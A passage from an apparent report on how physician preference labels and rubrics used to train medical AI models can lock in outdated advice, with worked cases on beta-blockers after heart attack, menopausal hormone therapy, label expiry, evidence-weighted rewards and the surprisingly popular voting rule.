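The 100 cardiologists in the example split 70 to 30 in favor of Answer A, which recommended the heart drugs. Suppose that in 1990 the developer asks 20 more cardiologists, and all of them choose Answer B. The combined vote is 70 to 50, so the reward model still scores Answer A higher. At β = 0.1, a language model that started out evenly split between the two answers would give Answer A in 97% of its replies. The developer would need 40 new votes, all for Answer B, to reach a tie.

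If the developer discards the old votes but keeps the model trained on them, the old votes still affect the result. Suppose the new votes run 70 to 30 for Answer B. Training the original model, which gave each answer equally often, on these votes would make it give Answer B in 99.98% of replies. But if the developer uses the model trained on the 1987 votes as the reference model, the new training exactly cancels the old, and the model gives each answer half the time.

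Some developers reuse physicians' work. *RubricsTree* (2026), a framework for grading health assistants, describes training Qwen models on HealthBench conversations that had consensus criteria. Its developers chose these conversations because agreement among physicians makes a reward less noisy, but agreement does not remove errors the physicians share. The reuse was only partial, because the reward came from RubricsTree's own criteria.

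A criterion that requires current advice can still reward outdated advice. *Health-SCORE* (2026), which presents reusable criteria for training health models, includes one that requires an answer to follow "the latest clinical guidelines related to the condition". The criterion names no date or document, so unless the developer supplies the guideline, the grading model has to rely on what it learned in training, which may be a guideline that has since been superseded. Graders are usually language models that have had preference training themselves, so earlier raters' opinions can also reach a new model through the grader.

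Physicians who use AI at work also become raters. In OpenEvidence's own contest, its tool had a larger lead among physicians who already had accounts. They may have recognized a style they liked, or opened accounts because the tool was good. Some may also have judged the answers by what the tool had previously told them.

### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that a loop of this kind can make a false belief permanent. In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown number, and each takes a new, imperfect measurement at every step. The people report their beliefs to the AI, which combines them and broadcasts the result. The people then combine that result with their own measurements. Everyone treats what they hear as independent evidence, but much of it repeats their own earlier opinions, so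 they count the same measurements repeatedly.

The outcome depends on how much they trust one another. If *N* − 1 people use the AI, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives the AI's (1 means as much as their own), the group settles on a wrong number when

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Otherwise it converges on the right one. The left side measures how much confidence returns from each trip around the loop per unit sent in. Above 1, the echoed confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements arrive at a steady rate and soon count for almost nothing. With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to push the left side above 1.

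That low threshold assumes that the AI adds up people's confidence, so 100 physicians with a weight of 0.1 each count as ten independent experts. If it averaged their views instead, giving each a weight of 0.01, the group would go wrong only if physicians trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each member of a large group less weight. A reward model that reproduces vote shares is closer to averaging, although a weak penalty then amplifies the majority view.

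Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents run by GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. Each agent held an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for young people. In every round, the agents consulted an "authority", which was the same model summarizing all their opinions. On each of the four topics, the agents' opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. The researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence during the simulation. The simulation therefore can't show whether a large trial would have broken the consensus, which the researchers want to study next.

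Their real-world data came from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. If models trained on users' messages narrow users' ideas, the variety of those ideas should fall faster after each model update. The researchers focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. By their main measure, variety turned downward at all three updates they could examine. Over the whole year, though, it fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. In a separate analysis of the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two of the changes were statistically significant. The researchers call this early-stage evidence because another change at about the same time could explain it.

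None of this directly concerns medical treatment. Opinion can also narrow without becoming less accurate, as it did when doctors accepted the vitamin E trials. The account of double counting is the useful part for developers. A physician who read one model's answer before rating the next model's answer doesn't give a fully independent rating, so it would help to record whether each rater consulted an AI system first.

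### Evidence from outside the loop

The strongest reason to doubt that medical opinion will lock in is that trial results don't depend on it. Patients in CAST lived or died regardless of what cardiologists believed, and a language model can't change a trial's result by repeating the old advice. But people in the mathematical model also keep taking new measurements, and above the threshold their opinions lock in anyway. Trials prevent lock-in only if physicians and developers give them much more weight than repeated opinion. Prevailing opinion can also affect which trials take place, as when cardiologists were reluctant to enroll patients in CAST.

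Searching the current literature also helps. *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (2026) compares systems that retrieve guidelines with models that answer from memory. On one medical test, GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting scored 85.3, and a system that retrieved guideline passages scored 90.5. On the hard version of HealthBench, simple retrieval scored 45.7. The paper's own system, VerClin, which keeps a model's reasoning consistent with guidelines, scored 50.4. But physicians' grading criteria often match guidelines, so retrieval may raise these scores more than it helps patients.

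A system with access to newer sources may also fail to use them. Kaul and Khurshid examined an answer that OpenEvidence gave about a real patient at the Mayo Clinic. The answer relied on 2018 guidelines that used a widely available substitute measurement, and it did not account for the patient's more precise laboratory results. It also didn't mention that newer guidelines might treat those results differently.

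### Building a correctable record

Dating labels is the easiest improvement, because software can add the date automatically. A developer should also ask for the date of the newest guideline or study the rater consulted. Without that second date, a label from 2026 may look current even though it rests on what the physician learned as a resident in 2005. Dates matter especially when the question refers to the present. According to Kaul and Khurshid, Google asked clinicians in its later comparisons "which answer better reflects the current consensus of the scientific and clinical community?" Ten years later, a reader would need to know when the clinician answered to interpret the reply. Chen and colleagues include versioning and long-term maintenance in their checklist for medical benchmarks. Of the 56 benchmarks they examined, 31 had no clear data audit or expert review, so many developers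 would have little existing practice to build on.

The record should also separate the rater's verdict from the reasons for it. For the 1987 question, the verdict is "Answer A is better", and the claim it depends on is "suppressing extra heartbeats prevents sudden death". Next to the claim, the developer records which patients it covers, its source and its evidence grade. When the CAST results are published, the developer can search for the claim and find every label that depends on it, including labels on questions that don't mention encainide. Writing out claims takes longer than choosing an answer, but many labels will share a claim, and a language model can draft the wording for a physician to check.

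This step fails if the source doesn't address the claim. Kaul and Khurshid describe a 28-year-old woman who was hospitalized nine times in a year with an inflamed pancreas. She had a variant in the gene that causes cystic fibrosis, and ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, cured the inflammation. Kaul and Khurshid wrote a multiple-choice question about her and ran it through an existing benchmark's automated checks, which compare answers with the drug's official label. Google's Gemini approved "ineffective" as the correct answer. After they attached the published case report, it chose "effective, with low certainty". Official labels limit what manufacturers can promote, and in some fields 30% to 80% of prescriptions fall outside them. A record therefore needs an entry for "the source doesn't address this", so that nobody mistakes the omission for evidence against a treatment.

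Raters should also say separately what guidelines recommend and what the evidence shows. In 1987, a careful cardiologist could have answered that most colleagues would treat the man, but that no trial had found that treatment reduced deaths. A claim deserves a closer look when the two answers differ this much. Answering the evidence question takes substantial reading, and OpenEvidence's raters spent only about two minutes on each comparison. It may be cheaper to have a few specialists in reviewing evidence answer that question once per claim, and have practicing physicians answer only the guideline question.

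Physicians who answer both from memory may give the same reply twice, which would make the consensus look better supported than it is. They also have a reason to lean toward the guideline. Kaul and Khurshid explain that following a guideline can protect an American physician against a malpractice claim, although departing from one isn't malpractice in itself. Raters may therefore prefer an answer that is easy to defend over one that suits the patient better.

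### Expiry dates

Labels with weaker support should be reviewed sooner. Neuman and colleagues' study of cardiology guidelines provides a rough basis for setting the intervals. Those in the table are calculated on the assumption that guideline editions appear six years apart and that recommendations change at a steady rate. Each interval is set so that there is a 10% chance that the guideline panel will have changed the recommendation before the review.

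| Support for the claim | Changed by the next edition | Review the label after |
|---|---|---|
| Several randomized trials | 9.5% | 6.3 years |
| One trial, or observational data | 19.0% | 3.0 years |
| Expert opinion | 26.3% | 2.1 years |

For 10,000 labels with the mix of evidence found in cardiology guidelines, this schedule requires about 3,800 reviews a year. If ten labels share each claim, the number falls to 380.

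Software can do part of the work. *GUIDE* (2026) describes an AI system for updating guidelines. Its developers tested it on 12 sets of material from British eye-care guidelines, and it found 89% of the relevant literature and agreed with 92% of the official recommendations. Each set took 162 minutes, including about 47 minutes of human work. At that rate, 380 reviews would need roughly 300 hours of human work a year, which a large developer could easily staff. But the 11% of the literature that the system missed could include a trial that would change a recommendation.

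When a label for an opinion-based claim expires, the review will often find no new trial. If the reviewer simply renews the label, an untested belief will look freshly confirmed, so the record should distinguish "new evidence agrees" from "no new evidence found". Deleting expired labels automatically would cause a different problem, because the reward model would then have to score answers to those questions using what it had learned from labels on other questions.

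### Withdrawing labels and retraining

A new trial result should prompt an immediate review of the labels it affects, even if they haven't expired. The developer needs someone to follow trial registries and journals, match each new result to the stored claims, and suspend the affected labels until a reviewer has read the trial. Suspending a label is safer than reversing it because a single result can mislead, as the favorable 1993 analysis of magnesium did. This process can't catch wrong practices that nobody tests, and by the earlier estimate most wrong practices are untested.

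Correcting the stored labels doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. With a rubric, the developer can edit one criterion and rescore old answers with little effort, but a reward model has to be retrained on the corrected labels. In both cases, the language model then needs another round of preference training, preferably starting from a reference model that the old labels haven't affected. Until then, the developer can include the new recommendation with each relevant question, although models often apply only part of an update.

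Retraining the model without the labels on encainide and flecainide can still leave traces of the old belief, because the labels that favor correcting other abnormal readings would remain. The developer should therefore test the new model on related questions as well as the one the trial settled.

### Rewards tied to guidelines

Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, propose basing the reward on guidelines. They criticize HealthBench for relying on expert opinion instead of the strongest clinical evidence. They say this reliance could build regional biases and individual physicians' habits into models. Automated grading could make this worse. They are particularly concerned about Africa, where a rubric may neglect tropical diseases or conflict with local guidelines.

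In their proposal, each criterion links to a specific version of a guideline that draws on systematic reviews and GRADE ratings. Criteria with better evidence earn more points, and a rule can override a guideline that doesn't suit the setting. Later patient outcomes feed back into the reward.

Weighting by evidence could change the scores on the 1987 rubric, which gave Answer A 100% and Answer B 47%. If the 8 points for prescribing a drug and repeating the heart recording counted for one-fifth as much, because they rest on opinion, and the 7 points for urgent symptoms and plain language stayed the same, Answer B would rise to 81%, though Answer A would still get full marks. If the cardiologist also added 4 points for stating that no trial has shown a survival benefit, Answer B would win by 87% to 68%. Without the weighting, the same addition left Answer A ahead by 79% to 58%. So the weighting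 helps most when the rubric also rewards an accurate account of the evidence.

The main difficulty is that guidelines also rest largely on opinion. If 46% of recommendations get very little weight, as the share in cardiology suggests, the reward for many answers will depend mostly on completeness and style. Guidelines also simplify treatment. Kaul and Khurshid point out that guideline writers have to keep plans simple enough for people to follow, and that the plans rarely explain when to backtrack because a drug is causing the symptom that seems to call for it.

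A link to a dated guideline is useful only if the developer acts on it when the guideline changes. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026) presents GUIDER, a method that rewards a model for following the steps in clinical guidelines, most of which are for cancer. The method improved both the models' accuracy and their adherence to guidelines. A trained model can work through the steps for a patient's case without being given the guideline. If an oncology panel changes its advice next year, the model will probably keep following the old advice until someone retrains it.

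Kaul and Khurshid also want developers to train models on patient outcomes, much as physicians learn during residency by seeing what happens to the people they treat. Outcome feedback seems to avoid the problems above, but it needs randomization or very careful adjustment for differences between patients, because nobody sees what would have happened to the same patients on a different treatment. Without either, a reward based on ordinary patient records could repeat the mistake of the observational studies that favored vitamin E.

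### When official advice changes without a new trial

The US childhood vaccine schedule shows why a reward shouldn't simply follow the latest official recommendations. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed every member of the government's vaccine advisory committee. That December, the new committee voted to stop recommending a hepatitis B shot at birth for all babies, leaving the decision to parents and doctors when the mother tests negative for the virus. In January 2026 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) went from recommending that every child be vaccinated against 17 diseases to recommending it for 11. It limited other vaccines, including those for rotavirus and influenza, to high-risk groups or left them to individual decisions.

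The health department justified the January change mainly by comparing the United States with other wealthy countries, many of which recommend fewer vaccines for all children. The American Academy of Pediatrics continued to recommend the broader list. A reward model linked to the CDC's schedule would have started marking down answers it had rewarded in December, while one linked to the academy's schedule would not have changed. Version control records changes to a recommendation's text, but a person still has to find out why the text changed.

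A developer who kept separate entries for guidelines and evidence could have recorded the disagreement without declaring a medical reversal. The guideline entry would list both schedules and their dates. The evidence entry would change only if a reviewer found new data on a vaccine's effectiveness or safety, or on how common the disease has become. The same rule would apply if an official body added a vaccine. Trusting only professional societies wouldn't fully solve the problem either, since they can be slow to accept evidence against their own practices.

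### One record through three beta-blocker trials

Beta-blockers slow the heart and reduce its workload. They became standard treatment after a heart attack. *Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Cosentino, Cutore and colleagues, 2026) cites a pooled analysis from the late 1990s in which long-term use reduced deaths by 23%. Most of the pooled trials took place before doctors routinely reopened blocked arteries soon after a heart attack.

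The benefit depends partly on the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. Doctors call 50% or more "preserved" and 40% to 49% "mildly reduced". Suppose that in late 2023 a physician compares two answers about a man with an ejection fraction of 55% and no other reason to take a beta-blocker. The physician prefers the answer that recommends the drug indefinitely to the one that says he probably doesn't need it. At the time, the European guideline advised doctors to consider beta-blockers for patients like him and graded the evidence as moderate.

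Three large tests of the practice then reported results. *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction and Preserved Ejection Fraction* (Yndigegn, Lindahl and colleagues, 2024) reported REDUCE-AMI. REBOOT followed in 2025, and *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction with preserved or mildly reduced ejection fraction* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) summarizes its results. *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction in Patients without Heart Failure* (Munkhaugen, Kristensen and Halvorsen, 2025) reported BETAMI-DANBLOCK, which combined a Norwegian and a Danish trial. In the last column, a number below 1 favors the drug, and the range in parentheses is the margin of error.

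| Trial | Patients and ejection fraction | Main outcome | With beta-blocker | Without | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDUCE-AMI | 5,020, at least 50% | Death or new heart attack | 7.9% | 8.3% | 0.96 (0.79 to 1.16) |
| REBOOT | 8,438, above 40% | Death, new heart attack, or hospital stay for heart failure | 7.5% | 7.3% | 1.04 (0.89 to 1.22) |
| BETAMI-DANBLOCK | 5,574, at least 40% | Death or any of five heart problems or strokes | 14.2% | 16.3% | 0.85 (0.75 to 0.98) |

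By this report's definitions, REDUCE-AMI and REBOOT are medical reversals and BETAMI-DANBLOCK is a reaffirmation. A developer who updated the label after each result would have reversed it in 2024 and might have changed it back in August 2025.

The broader main outcome in BETAMI-DANBLOCK doesn't explain its favorable result. Deaths and procedures to reopen arteries were about equal in the two groups. Most of the difference came from new heart attacks, which 5.0% of patients had with the drug and 6.7% without it. In REBOOT, 143 patients in each group had a new heart attack.

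*Treatment Effect of Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction* suggests that BETAMI-DANBLOCK included more patients with mildly reduced ejection fractions, who may benefit more. They made up about 15% of its patients and 12% of REBOOT's. Applying the pooled results for each group to those shares predicts hazard ratios of about 0.92 for BETAMI-DANBLOCK and 0.93 for REBOOT, so the difference in patient mix explains almost none of the gap between the trials. The same review notes that fewer patients in BETAMI-DANBLOCK took other protective drugs, which left more room for a beta-blocker to help. Chance may also have contributed. Patients and doctors knew who was taking the drug, which could have affected how often they looked for small heart attacks.

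Pooling the trials and separating patients by ejection fraction shows a benefit from beta-blockers at 40% to 49%, but no clear benefit at 50% or above. *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction* (2025) combined 17,801 patients with ejection fractions of at least 50%. Over about three and a half years, 8.1% of those on beta-blockers died, had another heart attack or developed heart failure, compared with 8.3% of the others. The hazard ratio was 0.97 (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.07). *β blockers after myocardial infarction with mildly reduced ejection fraction* (2025) combined 1,885 patients with ejection fractions of 40% to 49%. Their hazard ratio was 0.75 (0.58 to 0.97), or about ten fewer events for every 1,000 patients treated for a year.

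Munkhaugen, Bakken and colleagues, who ran the favorable trial, accept this distinction. Their paper *Secondary prevention with beta-blockers after myocardial infarction* (2026) concludes that the drugs help patients with mildly reduced heart function but not those with normal function and no other reason to take them.

The evidence entry in the label record would have changed as follows.

| Date | New evidence | Ejection fraction of 50% or more | Ejection fraction of 40% to 49% |
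|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | None since the older trials | Probably helps, but the trials predate modern treatment | Same entry |
| April 2024 | REDUCE-AMI | Doubtful. Suspend the label. | No change, since the trial left these patients out |
| August 2025 | REBOOT, BETAMI-DANBLOCK and the smaller pooled analysis | Trials conflict. Keep the label suspended. | Probably helps, now with direct evidence |
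| November 2025 | The larger pooled analysis | Little or no benefit from routine use. Replace the label. | No change |

The guideline entry changed more slowly. The American guideline of 2025 still strongly recommended starting a beta-blocker within a day for nearly all patients, whatever their ejection fraction, and gave this its highest evidence grade. A reward weighted by evidence grade would therefore have given the old advice full credit. According to the guideline, though, it was unknown how long patients with preserved function should keep taking the drug. In August 2026, the European Society of Cardiology's congress still included a talk in favor of ending beta-blocker use in these patients, *No more beta-blockers for post-myocardial infarction patients* (ESC, 2026).

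For the man with an ejection fraction of 55%, the new label should favor an answer that explains why routine long-term treatment is no longer well supported, without claiming that beta-blockers are useless after a heart attack. The pooled result is compatible with a 13% reduction in events, and patients with weaker hearts do benefit. A rubric could give points for checking the ejection fraction and for asking about other reasons to take the drug, such as an irregular heartbeat.

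Claims about whether a patient who already takes a beta-blocker should stop need their own record. epocrates' *ACC 2026* (2026) reports on SMART-DECISION, a trial of 2,540 stable patients at least a year after a heart attack, and concludes that stopping appears safe in selected patients. Cosentino and colleagues consider the evidence on stopping conflicting, partly because earlier data linked withdrawal to a rebound in the heart's workload. A developer who used the November 2025 result to reward "stop taking it" would be applying evidence about starting treatment to the decision to stop it.

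## Deciding when a dissenting answer deserves credit

If a developer changes labels only after trial results are published, correct answers that contradict the old labels lose marks until then. The developer could give credit for disagreeing with the experts, but most answers that disagree with them are wrong. If the consensus is wrong on 8% of questions, which is close to the earlier estimate, a developer who rewards dissent on randomly chosen questions rewards a wrong answer 92% of the time. Following dissent improves accuracy only if some signal flags mistaken consensus positions at least 11.5 times as often as sound ones, and the two signals with measured ratios fall far short. An answer that recommends standard care and reports the doubts about it is much less risky.

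### How reliable a signal has to be

Suppose the consensus is right on 920 of 1,000 questions, each with two possible answers. If the developer rewards the dissenting answer on 100 of the 1,000 questions, chosen at random, the model gains about 8 correct answers and loses about 92, so its accuracy falls from 92% to about 83.6%.

A flat bonus for dissent does the same kind of damage. Under the scoring formula applied earlier to the 1987 vote, adding one point to the dissenting answer's score would put it ahead whenever fewer than 73% of raters backed the consensus. The vote on the heart drugs was 70 to 30, so a model trained with this bonus at β = 0.1 would advise against the drugs in 82% of its replies. That advice would have saved lives in 1987, but the same bonus would do harm on every question where a 70% majority was right.

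To do better, the developer needs a signal, such as a weak evidence grade or a newly published trial. Let *e* be the share of questions on which the consensus is wrong. Let *s* be the share of those that the signal flags, and *f* the share of the remaining questions that it flags by mistake. Following the flags improves accuracy only if

*e* × *s* > (1 − *e*) × *f*, or equivalently *s* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

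When *e* is 8%, *s* / *f* must exceed 11.5. The threshold would be 24 if *e* were 4% and 3.8 if *e* were 21%, the ends of the earlier range.

The threshold also depends on how much harm each mistake does. If following a wrong practice does five times as much harm as abandoning a sound one, the required ratio falls from 11.5 to 2.3. The ratio rises if there are several ways to disagree, because a dissenter can be right that the standard treatment fails and still recommend something useless. If that happens half the time, the required ratio doubles from 11.5 to 23.

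Evidence grades fall far short of that. In the earlier estimate for cardiology, opinion-based recommendations made up 58% of those that panels later changed and 43% of those they kept, a ratio of 1.3. If guideline changes are a fair stand-in for errors, learning that a recommendation rests on opinion raises the chance that it is wrong from 8% to about 10%.

A signal can still be useful below the threshold. Suppose it flags 60% of the mistaken positions and 10% of the sound ones. Of the 140 questions it flags, the consensus is wrong on 48, so rewarding dissent on all of them would cut accuracy to 87.6%. But a reviewer who read only those 140 questions, 14% of the total, would see 60% of the errors.

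### The surprisingly popular answer

Most people asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania wrongly say yes. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg usually expect most people to get it wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) turned this into a voting rule in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the rule selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

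Suppose 65% of physicians endorse a practice. The endorsers predict that 90% of their colleagues will endorse it, and the others predict 75%, so the average prediction is about 85%. The alternative got 35% support when only about 15% was expected, so the alternative wins.

The reasoning behind the rule is that a majority might endorse a practice whether or not it works. Say that 95% of physicians would endorse it if it worked, and 65% if it didn't, because some would have seen evidence against it. Physicians who know this pattern, but aren't sure which case they are in, will predict support between 65% and 95%. Actual support of 65% is below every such prediction, which suggests that the practice doesn't work.

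Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 25 dermatologists with an average of 10.5 years of experience. The dermatologists judged from photographs whether 80 skin lesions were benign or malignant, and predicted how their colleagues would split. Biopsies had already settled each diagnosis. The rule agreed with the biopsies better than a majority vote or confidence-weighted votes did. Across all their experiments, which also covered state capitals, trivia and art prices, it made 21.3% fewer errors than the majority. The dermatology result is weak evidence by itself. In their simulations, a test with 50 questions and 30 people would show a significant advantage only 40% of the time.

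The art experiment most closely resembles a shared error among physicians. Gallery professionals tended to assume that an unfamiliar work was cheap. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The rule corrected for this by accepting the higher price when about 25% of the panel voted for it.

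Medical labels usually come from much smaller panels. HealthBench's consensus checks had two physicians per case, and the Nature Medicine comparison had three. The table applies the rule to panels of different sizes, using the percentages above and assuming that 8% of practices are wrong.

| Physicians on the panel | Wrong practices flagged | Sound practices flagged | Chance that a flagged practice is wrong |
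|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 14% | 31% |
| 12 | 96% | 12% | 41% |
| 30 | 99.8% | 6% | 59% |

With three physicians, a single dissenter triggers the rule. Only the panel of 30 passes the threshold, and that is under generous assumptions about how much support falls when a practice doesn't work. Nobody knows the actual drop, and if support fell only from 95% to 90%, even 30 physicians would not be enough.

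The rule also can't reveal evidence that no one on the panel has. For example, no way of counting votes in 1987 would have revealed what CAST later found. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that when the available evidence is incomplete or misleading, the answer that fits it best may be wrong. In *Hive Mind*, a Scientific American article, Prelec distinguishes widely known evidence from evidence concentrated in small groups, and the rule depends on the second kind. It is therefore suited to late errors, where some physicians have read the decisive trial and most have not.

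The "surprisingly popular" method favors the answer that more people choose than the group predicted. Before CAST, it might have favored leaving the extra heartbeats alone. About half of the cardiologists surveyed before the trial did not treat patients like those in it. Nobody asked them to predict what their colleagues did, but if they had guessed that 70% prescribed the drugs, not prescribing would have been the surprisingly popular choice. A developer can collect such predictions with one extra question per label, but should not tell raters that their predictions will decide which answer wins. Raters who knew this could help a favorite answer by predicting that few people would choose it.

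### Predicting results that nobody knows

Judging a practice before its trial results are available means making a forecast, and the rule does worse at forecasting. Lee, Danileiko and Vi give corrected results for 256 American football games in *Corrigendum for “Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games”*. Among people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable, the rule picked 170 winners, slightly fewer than a simple majority did. It was right on 41 games where the majority was wrong or tied, and wrong on 39 where the majority was right. This gives the rule a likelihood ratio of about 2 for detecting mistaken majorities. A signal with that ratio would raise the chance that a medical consensus is wrong from 8% to 15%.

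In *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) repeated the test on football, US elections and basketball. They also quizzed participants to find out who knew the subject.

| Forecasters and events | Majority correct | Surprisingly popular answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| All students, 216 football games | 53.9% | 51.4% |
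| Students with top quiz scores, same games | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| Self-described experts, 110 elections | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| People with top quiz scores, same elections | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Basketball fans, 465 games | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The rule did slightly better than the majority among people who had shown their knowledge and slightly worse among people who only claimed it. A medical license shows that a physician once passed an exam, which may be weak evidence that they can predict a trial's result. Statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight beat every version of the rule in all three experiments.

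Tested skill helps with diagnosis too. In *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation*, a simple vote among users of an image-labeling app was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.7% for a single dermatologist. Selecting and weighting people by their accuracy on training cases added 3 to 4 percentage points. That approach needs cases with known answers, which for medical reversals would be trials that reported after the physician had made a prediction.

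Games and elections are poor stand-ins for drug trials, but forecasts of trials can be worth following on a weaker signal. Researchers choose doubtful practices to test, and 24% to 40% of the published tests ended in a reversal. A signal needs a likelihood ratio of 3.2 at the 24% rate and 1.5 at the 40% rate, compared with 11.5 for endorsed practices in general. A forecaster with a ratio of 2 would be worth following at the 40% rate but not at the 24% rate.

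Any forecaster, whether a physician or a language model, should be compared with someone who knows only the reversal rate. Someone who gave every practice a 24% chance of failing, and was right about the average, would have a Brier score of 0.18 (lower is better). If the predicted and actual rates were both 40%, the score would be 0.24. A forecaster who can't score lower than this baseline has added nothing to the published counts, however good the explanations sound. As in the audit described earlier, a model should be tested only on trials that reported after its training ended.

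A forecaster can correctly predict a trial's result and still be wrong about the treatment. Trials sometimes miss a real benefit by chance, and a pessimist would get credit for each miss. Someone who predicted in 2023 that beta-blockers would fail in patients with preserved heart function would have been right about REDUCE-AMI and REBOOT and wrong about BETAMI-DANBLOCK, without changing their mind about the drug. Scoring forecasts against pooled results, when these exist, is fairer.

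### Asking both sides for a trial

A developer could credit a dissenting answer only if it cites a trial. This would filter out dissent based on instinct and let someone else check the claim. But wrong answers can cite trials too, as supporters of magnesium could have done in 1993. Experts can also cite the same trial for opposite conclusions, as the European liver association did with pentoxifylline.

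The citation is more informative if a reviewer checks that the trial tested the same practice in similar patients, compared it with a lesser alternative, and measured something patients care about. The isosorbide mononitrate trials would have failed the second check, and any trial that counted only extra heartbeats would have failed the third.

Raters who endorse standard care should have to meet the same requirement. If only dissenters need a trial, an untested consensus wins by default. A cardiologist who chose Answer A in 1987 would have had no suitable trial to cite. A practice without a trial may still be right, but the developer then knows that the label records a belief and gives neither side extra credit for evidence.

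### Reviewing answers first marked wrong

Physicists have recently encountered models that disagreed with the experts and were right. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems that the contributing physicists had solved. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access and software tools, solved 49 of them.

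The model initially scored lower because several of its answers differed from the reference solutions and the researchers counted them as errors. When the researchers looked more closely and consulted the contributors, they found subtle mistakes in the original solutions. In each of these cases, the model's answer matched the corrected solution. Using the original solutions as a reward would have trained the model away from correct physics.

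*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) audited older tests and found the same problem on a larger scale. Reviewers examined 98 questions from Humanity's Last Exam on which a model's answers had been marked wrong. They attributed 86 of these cases to errors in the test, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. They also found errors in 30 of the 50 questions in a test of condensed matter physics, which, like Humanity's Last Exam, was written by experts.

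How much credit a dissenting answer deserves depends heavily on who gives it. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, failed 29 of Chandra and colleagues' 50 problems under the same conditions, so when its answer differed from the reference, the model was usually wrong. When Astra's answer differed, there was good reason to recheck the reference. A developer can therefore save reviewers' time by starting with disagreements from models or raters that have been right before.

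Second review is harder in medicine than in physics, where a reviewer can redo a calculation to find out who was right. A cardiologist in 1987 could not have calculated whether flecainide saved lives. Like anyone searching the literature, second reviewers can catch only late errors, meaning those that published evidence already contradicts, though they can also confirm factual statements such as "no trial has shown a benefit".

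Reviewing only rejected answers also misses mistakes that the model and the expert share. In physics, a model is unlikely to reach the same wrong number as an expert by accident. In medicine, both may have learned a mistake from the same guideline, and the second reviewer would not see the answer because they agreed on it. A developer should also send the second reviewer some accepted answers, starting with those on weakly supported practices.

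### Hormone therapy after menopause

Doctors once widely prescribed hormones after menopause, partly to prevent chronic disease. In 2002, the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomized trial, reported that the risks of combined hormones outweighed the benefits for that purpose. According to CancerNetwork, an oncology news site, the trial's results led the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to change the labels of the whole class of drugs in January 2003.

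Many doctors then became wary of hormones even for severe hot flashes in women who had just reached menopause. John Lee, the emergency physician who writes hitdoc, argues that this overreaction also did harm. The trial had combined women who started hormones near menopause with women who started long after it, and reports treated the two groups as the same. Lee also cites estimates that avoiding hormones shortened lives, but these depend on who would have taken the drugs, so they are weaker evidence than the trial.

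The FDA has since partly reversed its position. In November 2025 it said it would remove boxed warnings, its most prominent kind, from more than 20 products, according to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025). According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the new labels would suggest starting treatment before age 60 or within 10 years of menopause. Products that contain only estrogen and act on the whole body would keep a boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining.

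In February 2026 the FDA approved new labels for six products. It said randomized studies show fewer deaths and fractures among women who start treatment within 10 years of menopause, but its announcement did not name the studies. EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026) reports that three estrogen patches also received new labels on October 30. Warnings about heart disease and breast cancer remain elsewhere in those labels. The agency convened no advisory committee, and officials said they could provide the supporting evidence later. The Medical Letter, a drug review bulletin, says the changes will probably increase use among younger women and that long-term safety data on them would be welcome.

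So three claims about hormones need separate labels. The claim that they relieve hot flashes was never overturned. The claim that women should take them to prevent chronic disease was overturned, and the new drug labels do not restore it for older women. The regulator now supports the claim that starting hormones early lowers the death rate, but the trials need a fresh review before a developer rewards that claim.

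Rewarding dissent would have worked badly here. In 2005 it would have favored offering hormones to a 52-year-old with severe hot flashes, which was reasonable, but it would equally have favored telling a 70-year-old to start them to protect her heart, because both answers disagreed with the prevailing caution. By November 2026, when *There's new guidance on menopause symptoms like hot flashes* (Ungar, 2026) reported a growing consensus in favor of treating symptoms, the first answer was no longer dissent.

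### A developer's rule on official positions

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants its Claude models to match their confidence to the evidence and reasoning, even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". It also wants them to disagree with experts when they have good reason, and it treats deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as dishonest.

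This rule gives no credit for disagreement alone. On hormone therapy, it would let a model describe the FDA's claim about death rates as less certain than the agency's announcement suggests. It would also have let a model in 2024 tell a woman near menopause that the boxed warning overstated her risk. On most questions, the rule would lead a model to agree with the official position because the evidence supports it.

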